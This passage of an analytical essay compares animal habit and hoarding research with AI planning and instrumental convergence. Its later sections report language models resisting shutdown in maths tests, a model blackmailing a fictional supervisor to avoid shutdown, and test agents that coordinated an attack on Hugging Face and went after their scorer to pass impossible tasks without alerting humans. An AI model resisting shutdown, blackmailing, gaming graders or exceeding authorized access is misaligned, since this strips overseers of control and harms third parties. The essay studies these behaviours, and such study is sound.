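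The A2C agent that disabled its off switch had much less need to plan. It was trained on a single layout, so one learned action per square would have been enough, but nobody has reported examining its internals. The only systems that certainly don't plan are those too simple to contain a search, such as a table of action values or the single-number policy that Krueger and colleagues trained. They show that training can produce far-sighted behaviour in a system that can't look ahead, but not how far such behaviour goes in a large network.

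Because of the same uncertainty, developers can't show that a system is unable to meet steps 4 and 5 of the classical argument just by pointing out that it has no search module, since the Sokoban network had none either. They would have to examine the trained network, and even then a failure to find planning would not prove much, because researchers can only probe for what they think to look for. In Sokoban they could guess that a plan would consist of directions on squares, but it is much less obvious what to look for in a system that writes software or runs a business. Even in Sokoban, the group that found no search in 2024 reported a search-like process in the same network a year later.

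An agent with an internal planner also won't necessarily use it to gain power. The parts of the Sokoban network that researchers have explained represent how boxes and the player move between squares. The network can recombine these parts in new levels, and Bush and colleagues found that the agent could revise its plans when walls appeared or disappeared. But if a level contained a lever that locked out a guard, these parts could not represent what pulling it does. Like AlphaGo, the network does not meet Carlsmith's condition of strategic awareness, because it has no model of the people who could switch it off. A network would be worrying if it had learned to plan and its training had also taught it about its operators. A large language model is much closer to this than any of the game players.

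## Habits and hoarding in animals

A hungry rat that presses a lever may expect food, or it may press only because pressing was rewarded in that place before. The two cases look the same to an observer. Animal psychologists worked on this problem decades before anyone looked for plans inside neural networks, and some of the behaviour they studied resembles the resource-gathering in the classical argument. Chimpanzees have worked for tokens and taken them from weaker cagemates, and squirrels, tits and jays store food before they need it.

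### Chimpanzees and poker chips

In experiments published in 1936, John Wolfe taught six young chimpanzees at Yale's primate laboratory to put white poker chips into a vending machine, which delivered a grape for each chip. Natural History's *Payday for Primates* (1947), a popular account of the work, reports that before the training the chips had interested them less than toys did. At first they also grabbed brass slugs, which fit the slot but bought nothing. Within a few days, they could all tell the chips from the slugs. Three females who shared a cage stole chips from one another and left the slugs on the floor.

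Wolfe then offered chips as a reward for work. The chimpanzees lifted a weighted handle as readily for chips as for grapes, but did no work when the machine held slugs. Moos, a six-year-old male, once collected 185 chips in ten minutes by lifting an 18-pound handle. He and a female called Bimba would work for chips that they couldn't use until the next day, but another male, Velt, stopped working if he had to wait an hour.

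The animals also competed for the chips. Bula, another female, took nearly all the chips in the cage she shared with Bimba, then pushed her away from the vending machine. Moos took chips from Velt so consistently that Velt stopped picking them up when Moos was present. In *Token transfer between mother and offspring chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, Tanaka and Yamamoto later studied such competition within families by scattering forty exchangeable tokens on a playroom floor.

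The chimpanzees gathered and defended objects they couldn't eat. Value may have passed back from the grape to the chip to the handle, as it does from the door to the key in Q-learning. In 1937, John Cowles reported that tokens could also reward chimpanzees for learning new tasks, which fits the idea that the tokens had acquired a value of their own.

Some writers thought the experiments showed more than this, because the chips seemed to serve as symbols. Skinner recalls in *Cumulative Record* that he trained a rat to behave similarly to show that operant conditioning, or learning from the consequences of one's actions, could explain the result. His rat is good evidence that an animal can acquire and spend tokens without understanding them as money, but it does not establish that the chimpanzees lacked that understanding.

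Two of Wolfe's observations suggest that they had some. When Moos started a ten-minute session with 30 chips, he lifted the handle only 13 times, compared with 100 or more most times he started with none. A planner with enough chips would behave this way, but Moos could see the pile and could have learned to react to its size. Bula's case is harder to explain as a reaction. A yellow chip bought a ride back to the living quarters on the experimenter's shoulders. Once, while she was buying grapes with blue chips, the experimenter put a white rat on the floor beside her. She edged around it, picked up a yellow chip, put it in the slot by the door and jumped onto his back. She seems to have chosen the chip for its result in a situation she had not met before, though this is a single anecdote from a light-hearted magazine article.

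Nobody gave these chimpanzees a proper devaluation test, such as feeding them grapes until they wanted no more and then offering chips. Something close to one happened by accident with a monkey called Trader. A psychologist had taught him that white chips bought banana, blue chips peanuts and green chips bread, while yellow chips bought nothing. Trader wouldn't eat bread, yet he occasionally handed in green chips, and sometimes yellow ones, usually just after eating a lot of his favourite food. Trading seems to have become slightly attractive in itself. He used white chips most often, though, so what a chip bought still mattered.

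An attraction to tokens can also depend on being able to exchange them soon. When Bourjade and colleagues (2012) let capuchin monkeys and Tonkean macaques collect tokens that they could exchange only later, most of the monkeys collected none.

### Working for spoiled food

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed the devaluation test in the early 1980s. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind for free. Away from the lever, they then paired one of the foods with an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea, until the rats refused to eat it. They returned the rats to the lever, which now delivered no food, so the rats could not learn anything new about pressing during the test.

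The rats pressed less when the spoiled food was the one they had earned by pressing than when it was the free one. Nausea alone can't explain the difference, because both groups had been sick. Like a planner, the rats must have combined two separately learned facts, that pressing brings a certain food and that this food is now bad.

Adams (1982) then found that the result depended on practice. Rats that had pressed the lever 100 times for food pressed less after the experimenters spoiled the food, but rats that had pressed it 500 times kept pressing about as much as rats whose food was still good. The usual interpretation is that long training turns a goal-directed action into a habit, which the surroundings trigger automatically (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018, *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*). Rats pressing the same lever can therefore behave like a planner or like a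 table of action values, depending on how much they have practiced.

Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan (2005) explained the change by proposing that the brain has two controllers. The model-based controller works out what each action would lead to and how much the result is worth now. The model-free controller stores a value for each action, as the cart's table does. Each controller tracks how uncertain its estimates are, and the animal follows the controller whose estimates are less uncertain.

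Early in training, the model-based controller is more reliable because it can use each new fact in all its calculations, while the model-free controller needs many repetitions to pass value back from the food to the lever. Once the model-free controller's stored values become accurate, it takes over, because the model-based controller still makes small errors at each step it simulates. The value the model-free controller assigns to pressing the lever then stays the same even if the food's value changes elsewhere.

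*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (2011) gives a different reason for the same switch. Planning is accurate but slow, so once an action has become routine, the added accuracy is no longer worth the delay. In both accounts, the animal can still plan but stops doing so for this action.

Daw and colleagues' account also predicts that habits are weakest close to the reward, where the model-based controller has to look only one step ahead. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1* (2013) reports a result of this kind in rats given amphetamine, which speeds up habit formation. After the experimenters spoiled the food, these rats pressed the lever as often as rats whose food was still good, but they visited the food tray less. An AI system with a similar mix of controllers might keep accumulating a resource after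 it had stopped pursuing what the resource was for.

In the same study, the habit was easy to correct. Once the lever delivered the nauseating food again, rats that had received no further drug pressed it less. A habit like this persists because the animal does not experience its consequences, and it weakens when they directly follow the action.

Repetition is also less important than Adams's result suggests. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* (2017), each trial began with the lever sliding into the rat's chamber. The 13 rats adjusted to devaluation after one training session but had stopped doing so within six. By contrast, *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* (2022) describes rats that had worked for alcohol in at least 100 sessions and still pressed less after drinking their fill. A clear signal to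 act may therefore do more to create a habit than long practice. *Stimulus control of habits* (2023) reports that rats' habits are specific to the stimulus they learned with, so a habit that persists when it is useless may still disappear without its cue.

### The difficulty of training habits in people

Researchers have had trouble producing the same shift in people. When de Wit and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2018, only one experiment had succeeded. Tricomi and colleagues (2009) trained volunteers to press keys for two snacks, then let them eat one of the snacks until they were full. Volunteers who had trained for three days then pressed the key for the unwanted snack more than volunteers who had trained for one day.

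De Wit and colleagues tried to produce habits through long training in five experiments between 2011 and 2016, and all five failed, including two attempts to repeat Tricomi's. In one, 74 students learned to avoid a mild electric shock to either wrist by pressing a foot pedal on the same side. Some had 6 practice trials and others 99. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, told the students they had done so, and counted how often they still pressed the pedal for that side. Students with more practice did not show stronger habits.

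The longer training may still have been too short, or people may find it easy to keep thinking about such a simple task. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, used a different test, in which responding starts to prevent the reward instead of producing it, but they did not detect the expected habits either.

Some apparent habits may also be measurement errors. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that if experimenters fail to make a reward undesirable, people who deliberately keep pursuing it will appear to be acting out of habit. De Wit and colleagues raise the possibility that patients with compulsive disorders who keep responding for a worthless outcome have weak goal-directed control but normal habits. Similarly, the maze agent that collected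 useless keys may simply have planned badly.

### Food stores without experience of hunger

Rats and chimpanzees had to learn that levers and chips were useful, but squirrels bury nuts without having to learn that storing food is useful. According to Lernhelfer's *Kaspar-Hauser-Versuche*, a German school reference on animals raised in isolation, squirrels raised alone on powdered food went through the whole routine with their first nut. They scraped at the ground, put the nut down, covered it and tamped down the surface, as an experienced squirrel does.

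Eibl-Eibesfeldt (1963), in *Angeborenes und Erworbenes im Verhalten einiger Säuger*, studied squirrels and other mammals that he had reared in this way. On a bare floor with no soil to move, the squirrels made the same scraping and covering movements, even though the nut stayed in full view. A squirrel trying to hide the nut would have had a reason to stop or look for a better place.

Hunger isn't necessary for hoarding either. Jacobs (1991) found that hand-raised grey squirrels that had always had plenty of food also buried nuts. Because squirrels don't start storing until they are full, she first gave each one 10 to 15 shelled hazelnuts to eat. They begin preparing for shortage in the same state that makes a rat stop working for food.

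Young ravens and scrub-jays also start making storing movements before those movements can serve their purpose. *Development of cognition in corvids* (2026), a review of research on the crow family, reports that these birds begin pushing objects into the ground before they can retrieve a fully hidden item by themselves. Their storing becomes more functional at around the time they gain this ability.

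O'Hagan, Donley and colleagues (2025), in *Responses of coal tits (Periparus ater) to aversive food*, came across a similar effect while trying to train birds for another study. They had soaked some pieces of peanut in bitter quinine to punish wrong choices. Seven coal tits ate 71% of the ordinary pieces they took but only 22% of the bitter ones. They stored 45% of the bitter pieces and 16% of the ordinary ones, but among the pieces they didn't eat, they stored both kinds equally often. In a second experiment with larger pieces, no bird finished a bitter one, yet the birds stored 55% of them and 66% of the ordinary ones. Half an hour later they retrieved both kinds equally often and put two thirds of what they retrieved back into storage.

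O'Hagan and colleagues describe the decision to store as compulsive and automatic, regardless of the food's value, but their data support a slightly weaker claim. In the second experiment, the birds dropped and abandoned 36% of the bitter pieces but only 8% of the others, so taste had some influence. They also ate some of the bitter pieces later, when no other food was in sight, so storing them had some use.

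### Do scrub-jays plan for breakfast?

The best-known evidence that some animals store food for a future need comes from Raby and colleagues (2007), who tested California scrub-jays. On six consecutive days, each bird started the day in one of two compartments, one where it got food immediately and one where it had to wait two hours. On the sixth evening, the birds had their only chance to store food in both compartments, and they stored more in the one where they had gone hungry. In a second experiment, each compartment offered a different food in the morning, and the birds tended to store in each compartment the food it had lacked.

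The birds stored food there only once, so they had no chance to learn from the results. *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* (2021) argues that this rules out one simple explanation based on remembered associations, and that the results appear consistent with planning. *Episodic memory in animals?* (2025) connects the experiments with the idea that remembering a particular event helps an animal prepare for the next one.

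But a bird could get the same results by following a rule such as "store more of a food wherever it has been scarce". This rule uses only past experience and would tend to keep a bird well supplied without any thought of the next morning. The 2021 paper tested the rule against planning in Eurasian jays, in a setup where the two should produce different storage patterns. The jays followed neither pattern and spread their food fairly evenly.

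*No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)* (2014) found that the birds stored as much food when they would get it back after 49 hours as after one. They may not represent the delay, or may not mind it. They will store food even if they never recover any of it. But the paper also cites an experiment by Correia and colleagues in which scrub-jays seemed to set aside what they currently wanted and store what they would want later. If that result is right, the same bird has both a strong instinct to store food and some ability to direct it by foresight, and the amount it stores is little evidence of which is at work.

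### The search that natural selection did

*A Game of Hide and Seek* (2015) points out that a hoarder must hide food where it can find it again but thieves can't. Scattering the food reduces the risk of losing it all at once, but requires more memory than keeping it in one place. A young squirrel stores its first nut without having compared these options. Natural selection shaped its behavior, because over many generations squirrels that stored food well left more descendants than squirrels that didn't.

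The squirrel's instinct is therefore a case of amortized optimization. It shows that the search for a useful behaviour can take place before an animal is born, and that the animal need not inherit any record of the reasons for it. This also explains why squirrels scrape at bare floors. Their ancestors lived where there was soil, so selection could not favour those that checked for it. Because the instinct still came from a search, it does not show that useful resource-gathering can arise without one.

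Squirrels can hoard nuts without planning for winter because, over many winters, stored nuts kept their ancestors alive. Training can likewise give a neural network habits that don't depend on planning, but taking control from operators has no similar history of selection.

Food storing by squirrels, tits and jays is also weak evidence for instrumental convergence among systems with unrelated goals. Natural selection favours survival and reproduction in every species, whereas developers can train networks for almost any task.

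## Language models with and without written reasoning

A language model first learns to predict text, much of which records what people did after thinking ahead. It can therefore rely on planning that people have already done, much as a squirrel relies on behavior shaped by natural selection. But a language model can also think ahead in writing, so it is a mixed case between systems that plan and systems that do not.

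The network produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, running its input through a fixed number of layers each time. If that pass only maps the text so far to a likely next token, the network is a reactive policy, although Claude's choice of rhymes in advance suggests that some planning can happen before a word appears. Each token is added to the input for the next pass, so the network can write down three options, what each would lead to, and which one to choose. The whole system has then compared courses of action by their predicted consequences, which is planning, even if every pass was only a reaction. If developers let the model run commands and read the results, it can also search by trial and error.

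### Do the goals concern the text or the world?

Turner and a commenter called Ofer disagreed about whether instrumental convergence applies to a system that only outputs text. Their example was a chatbot that sells things to customers. Suppose its state is all the text written so far. Every message it could send then leads to a different state, it can never return to an earlier state, and it always has the same number of messages to choose from, whatever the customer does. If each state's reward is drawn independently, all states have equal power by Turner's measure, and optimal policies do not tend to select some messages over others.

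Ofer asked about a chatbot whose reward is the money the customer pays. Its best message might be one that gets the customer to run a program that takes over other computers and stops anyone from interfering. Turner answered that this was one reward function, while instrumental convergence is a claim about most reward functions. Ofer thought we should instead weight reward functions by how likely we are to meet an AI system that pursues them. He also pointed out that adding a log of the agent's past actions turns any environment into the same kind of branching tree. It would be strange if a log that affects nothing removed an agent's reasons to avoid shutdown.

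Turner agreed that adding the log makes the tendency disappear if we count every reward function defined over the world and the log together. But the goals people want to give an agent have more structure than most of those functions. Reward functions that depend only on the world still favour avoiding shutdown after the log is added. He therefore expected to see instrumental convergence in practice.

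How often a chatbot's best opening is polite can depend on whether we assign rewards to transcripts or to results. Suppose a sales chatbot sends three messages and has two options for each, so there are eight possible transcripts. If it opens rudely, the customer leaves and buys nothing, whatever it writes next. If it opens politely, the other two messages determine which of four products the customer buys. When we randomly assign eight different rewards to the eight transcripts, the rude opening is best half the time. When we randomly assign five different rewards to the five results (no sale or one of the four products), the polite opening is best four times out of five.

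The count that applies to a language model depends on its training. When a model learns to predict a document, only the text matters, and the model's guesses don't change the document. But when developers reward a model for writing a working program, the reward depends on the text's effect on a computer, so Ofer's way of counting is more appropriate. Turner's argument also requires that the agent can always keep writing. He accepted that the argument fails if somebody can shut the agent off, as in the best-known tests.

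### Shutdown in the middle of a maths test

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses the most comprehensive of these tests, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, and each model had to run a command to get the next problem. Partway through, a message said that running the command again would shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

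The researchers then added an instruction to comply with shutdown. GPT-5's resistance rate fell to 0% and o3's to 2%, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Telling Grok 4 to allow the shutdown even if this interfered with its task lowered its rate only to 67%. The rate fell to 2% when the researchers also told it that this instruction took priority over any other.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* describes a similar test, mainly of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The shutdown message arrived with the third problem, before the model had submitted any answers. The criterion was stricter than Palisade's, because doing anything before running the command, even looking briefly at the files, counted as a failure to comply. Each version ran 1,000 times.

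| Version of the test | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once |
|---|---|
| Instructions do not mention shutdown | 7% |
| Instructions warn of a possible shutdown and require compliance | 84% |
| Instructions also put shutdown ahead of every other instruction | 100% |
| As above, and the model will be wiped and replaced by a newer one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown request comes after the answers are in | 100% |

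In the last three versions, o3 and OpenAI's o4-mini also complied in all of their 500 runs. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate is probably below about 0.3%, so rare resistance remains possible. Part of the improvement came from clearer instructions. Gemini sometimes treated accepting shutdown as doing nothing, so the improved instructions specified that it should keep running the command.

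The last row of the table resembles a devaluation test. Staying on had been useful for finishing the maths, and once the maths was done, the models stopped avoiding shutdown. If training had given them a strong habit of avoiding shutdown, like the habit that kept the rats pressing for spoiled food, they should have avoided it here too. The result does not prove that the models planned, since a reactive network could have learned to treat a finished task as a cue to stop.

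Gemini's written reasoning supports the same interpretation. Whenever it failed to comply in the version with the simple warning, it wrote that it had to complete its main task or at least save its progress. In 33% of its failures under the original instructions, and in 89% of the rarer failures with the warning, it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the real challenge.

### A drive, or a conclusion reached each time

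Google DeepMind blamed ambiguous instructions for the resistance. A commenter on the post preferred the explanation that the models recognize that staying on is useful but give explicit instructions more weight. He expected longer reward-based training to strengthen this kind of reasoning and doubted that developers could forbid every harmful method in advance.

One of the researchers replied that a model in such a test may avoid shutdown either because shutdown would prevent it from completing its assigned task or because it has acquired a general tendency to preserve itself whenever it has the choice. He thought the first was enough to explain the results. The commenter saw little practical difference, because a model that works out in every conversation that staying on is useful will behave much like one with a permanent drive to preserve itself.

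The researcher and the commenter disagreed about how much control developers would keep. The researcher argued that if a model takes its goals from its instructions, developers can add a rule that overrides the goal, and better models will understand such rules better. The commenter thought that a rule against one harmful means would still allow others.

For systems that do not plan, the distinction matters more than it did to the commenter. A model that works out in writing why it should stay on is carrying out steps 4 and 5 of the classical argument, and a system that cannot do this would not reach the same conclusion. Only the general tendency could operate without reasoning, and these tests gave no clear sign of it. Another commenter proposed giving the model a goal through further training instead of instructions, which would be a better way to look for that tendency.

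Ambiguous instructions are a less convincing explanation for Grok 4, which Google DeepMind did not test. Grok 4 resisted shutdown in two thirds of its runs even when clearly instructed to accept it, even if that meant not finishing the task. Thorstad treats this as largely a problem with one model out of thirteen and reads most results for the other twelve as evidence against widespread resistance. This is a fair summary of how common the behaviour is, but Grok 4's results are enough to show that clear instructions do not always prevent it.

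### Blackmail in a fictional company

Anthropic's 2025 study of "agentic misalignment", by Lynch and colleagues, involved a more elaborate means to power. In the case Thorstad recounts, Claude 4 could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at five o'clock and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

Blackmail looks more like a new means for Claude than anything models tried in the maths test, such as renaming a file, which they had probably done many times for ordinary reasons. Anthropic presumably never rewarded Claude for blackmail. But Claude's training text certainly included accounts of it, and a secret affair discovered hours before a deadline is a familiar plot. Correctly predicting a blackmailer's next line improves the model's score, though nobody intends the model to act on it. It is therefore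 hard to say whether the blackmail counts as passing a transfer test.

One commenter on the Google DeepMind post took the Anthropic study to show that models resist shutdown even without a specific goal. If so, they don't resist only to finish an assigned task. It would still be unclear whether they value their own survival or are writing what a threatened character would do.

### Does more reasoning make errors more consistent?

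A system that pursues power over many steps has to keep heading in the same direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured whether language models' errors have this consistency. They ran each question at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that remains after averaging over the runs, as when a model always chooses the same wrong answer. Variance is the part that comes from differences between the runs. Error-incoherence is the share of the error due to variance. It is 0 if a model always fails in the same way, and it approaches 1 as the failures become inconsistent.

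The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. In every case, the errors were more incoherent on tasks where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder tasks take longer, which could explain this, so the researchers also compared runs on the same task. The longer half of the runs was more incoherent than the shorter half, though about equally accurate. When they asked Sonnet 4 an open-ended question about being disconnected, it gave a different answer nearly every time.

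They also varied how much reasoning they allowed the same model on the science questions. Larger reasoning budgets improved accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. So allowing more reasoning does not by itself make a model's errors less consistent. The inconsistent runs are the ones that happen to become long, perhaps because the model has lost track of the problem. The experiment compared less reasoning with more on questions with a known answer, and it didn't measure how often a model would seek power in either condition.

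Another of their experiments bears more directly on amortized optimization. They trained networks to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface, by predicting its next step from the current position. Each network then had to continue from its own predictions, and its errors became more incoherent with every step. Larger networks came closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to move toward it consistently.

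This supports the objection that learned reactions do not reach far enough. Averaging several attempts reduces variance in proportion to their number, but an agent acting in the world usually can't undo a step to try it again.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that capable AI systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their measure supports this less strongly than it seems to, because it compares separate runs and doesn't test whether the actions within one run fit together. Suppose an agent should accept shutdown but resists in a fraction p of its runs, and we score resistance as 1 and acceptance as 0. The average squared error is p, the squared bias is p², and the variance is p(1 − p), so the incoherence, which is the share of the error due to variance, is 1 − p. An agent that resists once in ten runs has an incoherence of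 0.9, even if it carries out an excellent plan each time it resists.

They also argue that almost none of the ways a complex system could behave amount to optimizing a fixed objective, so we should not expect a model to do so without considerable effort. But developers do put considerable effort into making models pursue results. Like the theorems that count reward functions, the argument is also weak evidence about probability unless training picks among the possibilities at random.

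The most important limitation, which the paper acknowledges, is that its tasks had well-specified objectives. If the training reward differs from what developers intended, as when a model can fool an automatic scorer, the researchers expect consistent errors toward the wrong objective to dominate as models improve.

### What agents wrote during the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness. An estimated 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and most or all of the rest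 were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They had AI agents sort the reasons expressed by 100 of the attackers, who all joined during the busiest hour. An attacker could have several reasons.

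| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

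The investigators did not have time to check this sorting carefully. They also warn that GPT-5.6 Sol, the AI system they used for analysis, was one of the models under investigation and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. Still, the interest in the scorer is too common to be explained by a few wrong labels. Many agents had concluded that their task was impossible and were looking for a way to pass anyway.

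Some of the reasoning is planning by any definition. Just before submitting its answer, one agent considered whether to go through with a risky experiment on the scorer. It was more than 90% confident in its existing method, put the chance that the experiment would help below 5%, and put the risk of spoiling its submission above 10%, so it cancelled the experiment. Another agent, which coordinated hundreds of others, hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs in the test. When the agents it had assigned to look found no connection, it appeared to lose interest in the attack, as a planner should when a means proves useless.

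The agents had worked out early on how to produce the answers the test required, but they based their plans on the belief that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. According to the investigators, OpenAI's scorer did neither, so the agents could have received full marks without attacking anybody.

Other decisions look more like reactions. Agents often joined whatever project was under way without much thought about whether it would help with their own task, and more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack took part. Many had no clear account of what they would gain and were looking for something interesting. Two thirds sought broadly useful infrastructure or credentials. The classical argument predicts this kind of resource-gathering, but we would also expect it from a system that had become attracted to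 credentials as the maze agent was to keys. We can't determine from the transcripts which explanation is correct.

The agents showed little sign of wanting to survive for its own sake. As in the maths test, they seem to have valued continuing to run mostly for what they could still achieve. Several volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their runs, so that others could learn from the result. One with a very large remaining budget hesitated, then agreed after other agents pressured it, writing "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Many of the volunteers believed that they could no longer pass.

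The agents also knew they were doing something they were not supposed to do. One wrote that the user had authorized only the target server, and another continued because "task impossible, peers doing it." At least one agent recognized the attack as malicious and did not take part. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

### Imitation, ambiguity and rewarded success

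The three usual explanations for such behaviour are that models imitate human text, that their instructions are ambiguous, and that training rewards them for completing tasks. Some of these explanations fit the evidence better than others.

Imitation fits the blackmail case best, and much of what the agents wrote on the message board sounds like people working together under pressure. It fits the maths test less well. Human writing has many characters, including fictional machines, who resist being replaced, yet Gemini showed no resistance in 1,000 runs when told that a newer model would replace it. Later training may have suppressed the imitated behaviour, but if so, imitation alone does not predict when that behaviour appears.

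Ambiguous instructions explain most of what Google DeepMind observed, but not the Hugging Face attack. The ExploitGym instructions clearly told agents to use only the specified weakness, and Wijk and colleagues found that agents discussed this restriction at length while trying to get around it.

Training that rewards success could explain both cases. Under such training, we would expect a model to avoid shutdown while a task is unfinished and accept it afterwards, and we would expect agents with impossible tasks to turn their attention to whatever decides whether they pass. The study of o3 by Apollo Research and OpenAI independently supports this explanation. It comes closest to comparing the same model with less and more training by reward, and it found that beliefs about the grader influenced the later version much more. Rewarding success doesn't obviously explain why agents gave up their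 own chances in order to help others. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases, but the investigation did not examine how training produced their behaviour.

These explanations can also apply together. A model could learn from human text what blackmail is and how to break into a computer, and learn from reward to keep trying until it succeeds. It would then have a much larger repertoire than the reinforcement learning agents in small environments had.

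### What written plans leave open

Agents that compare consequences in writing are planners, so only if their behaviour continued without the written reasoning could we use it to learn about systems that don't plan. Wijk and colleagues could not check whether it did, because they could not query the research model that most of the agents ran on.

The written plan may also not have caused the action. A model could have a learned tendency to pick up credentials and then produce a sensible-sounding reason for it. Researchers showed that the Sokoban agent's plan affected its actions by changing the plan and observing that the agent took another route. The same test is easier with written reasoning, since anyone can read it. Researchers could replace the sentence in which a model decides to avoid shutdown with one in which it decides to accept shutdown, and see whether its next command changes.

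Researchers could also run the maths test twice on the same model, once letting it reason first and once making it act immediately. A model that needs written reasoning to solve the problems would also be worse at disabling a shutdown script without it, so counting only successful resistance would mistake a lack of skill for willingness to comply. Google DeepMind's stricter criterion reduces this problem because it depends only on what the model does first. If the model still tried to avoid shutdown when it had to act immediately, the tendency would not depend on a written plan, although the network might have looked ahead internally.
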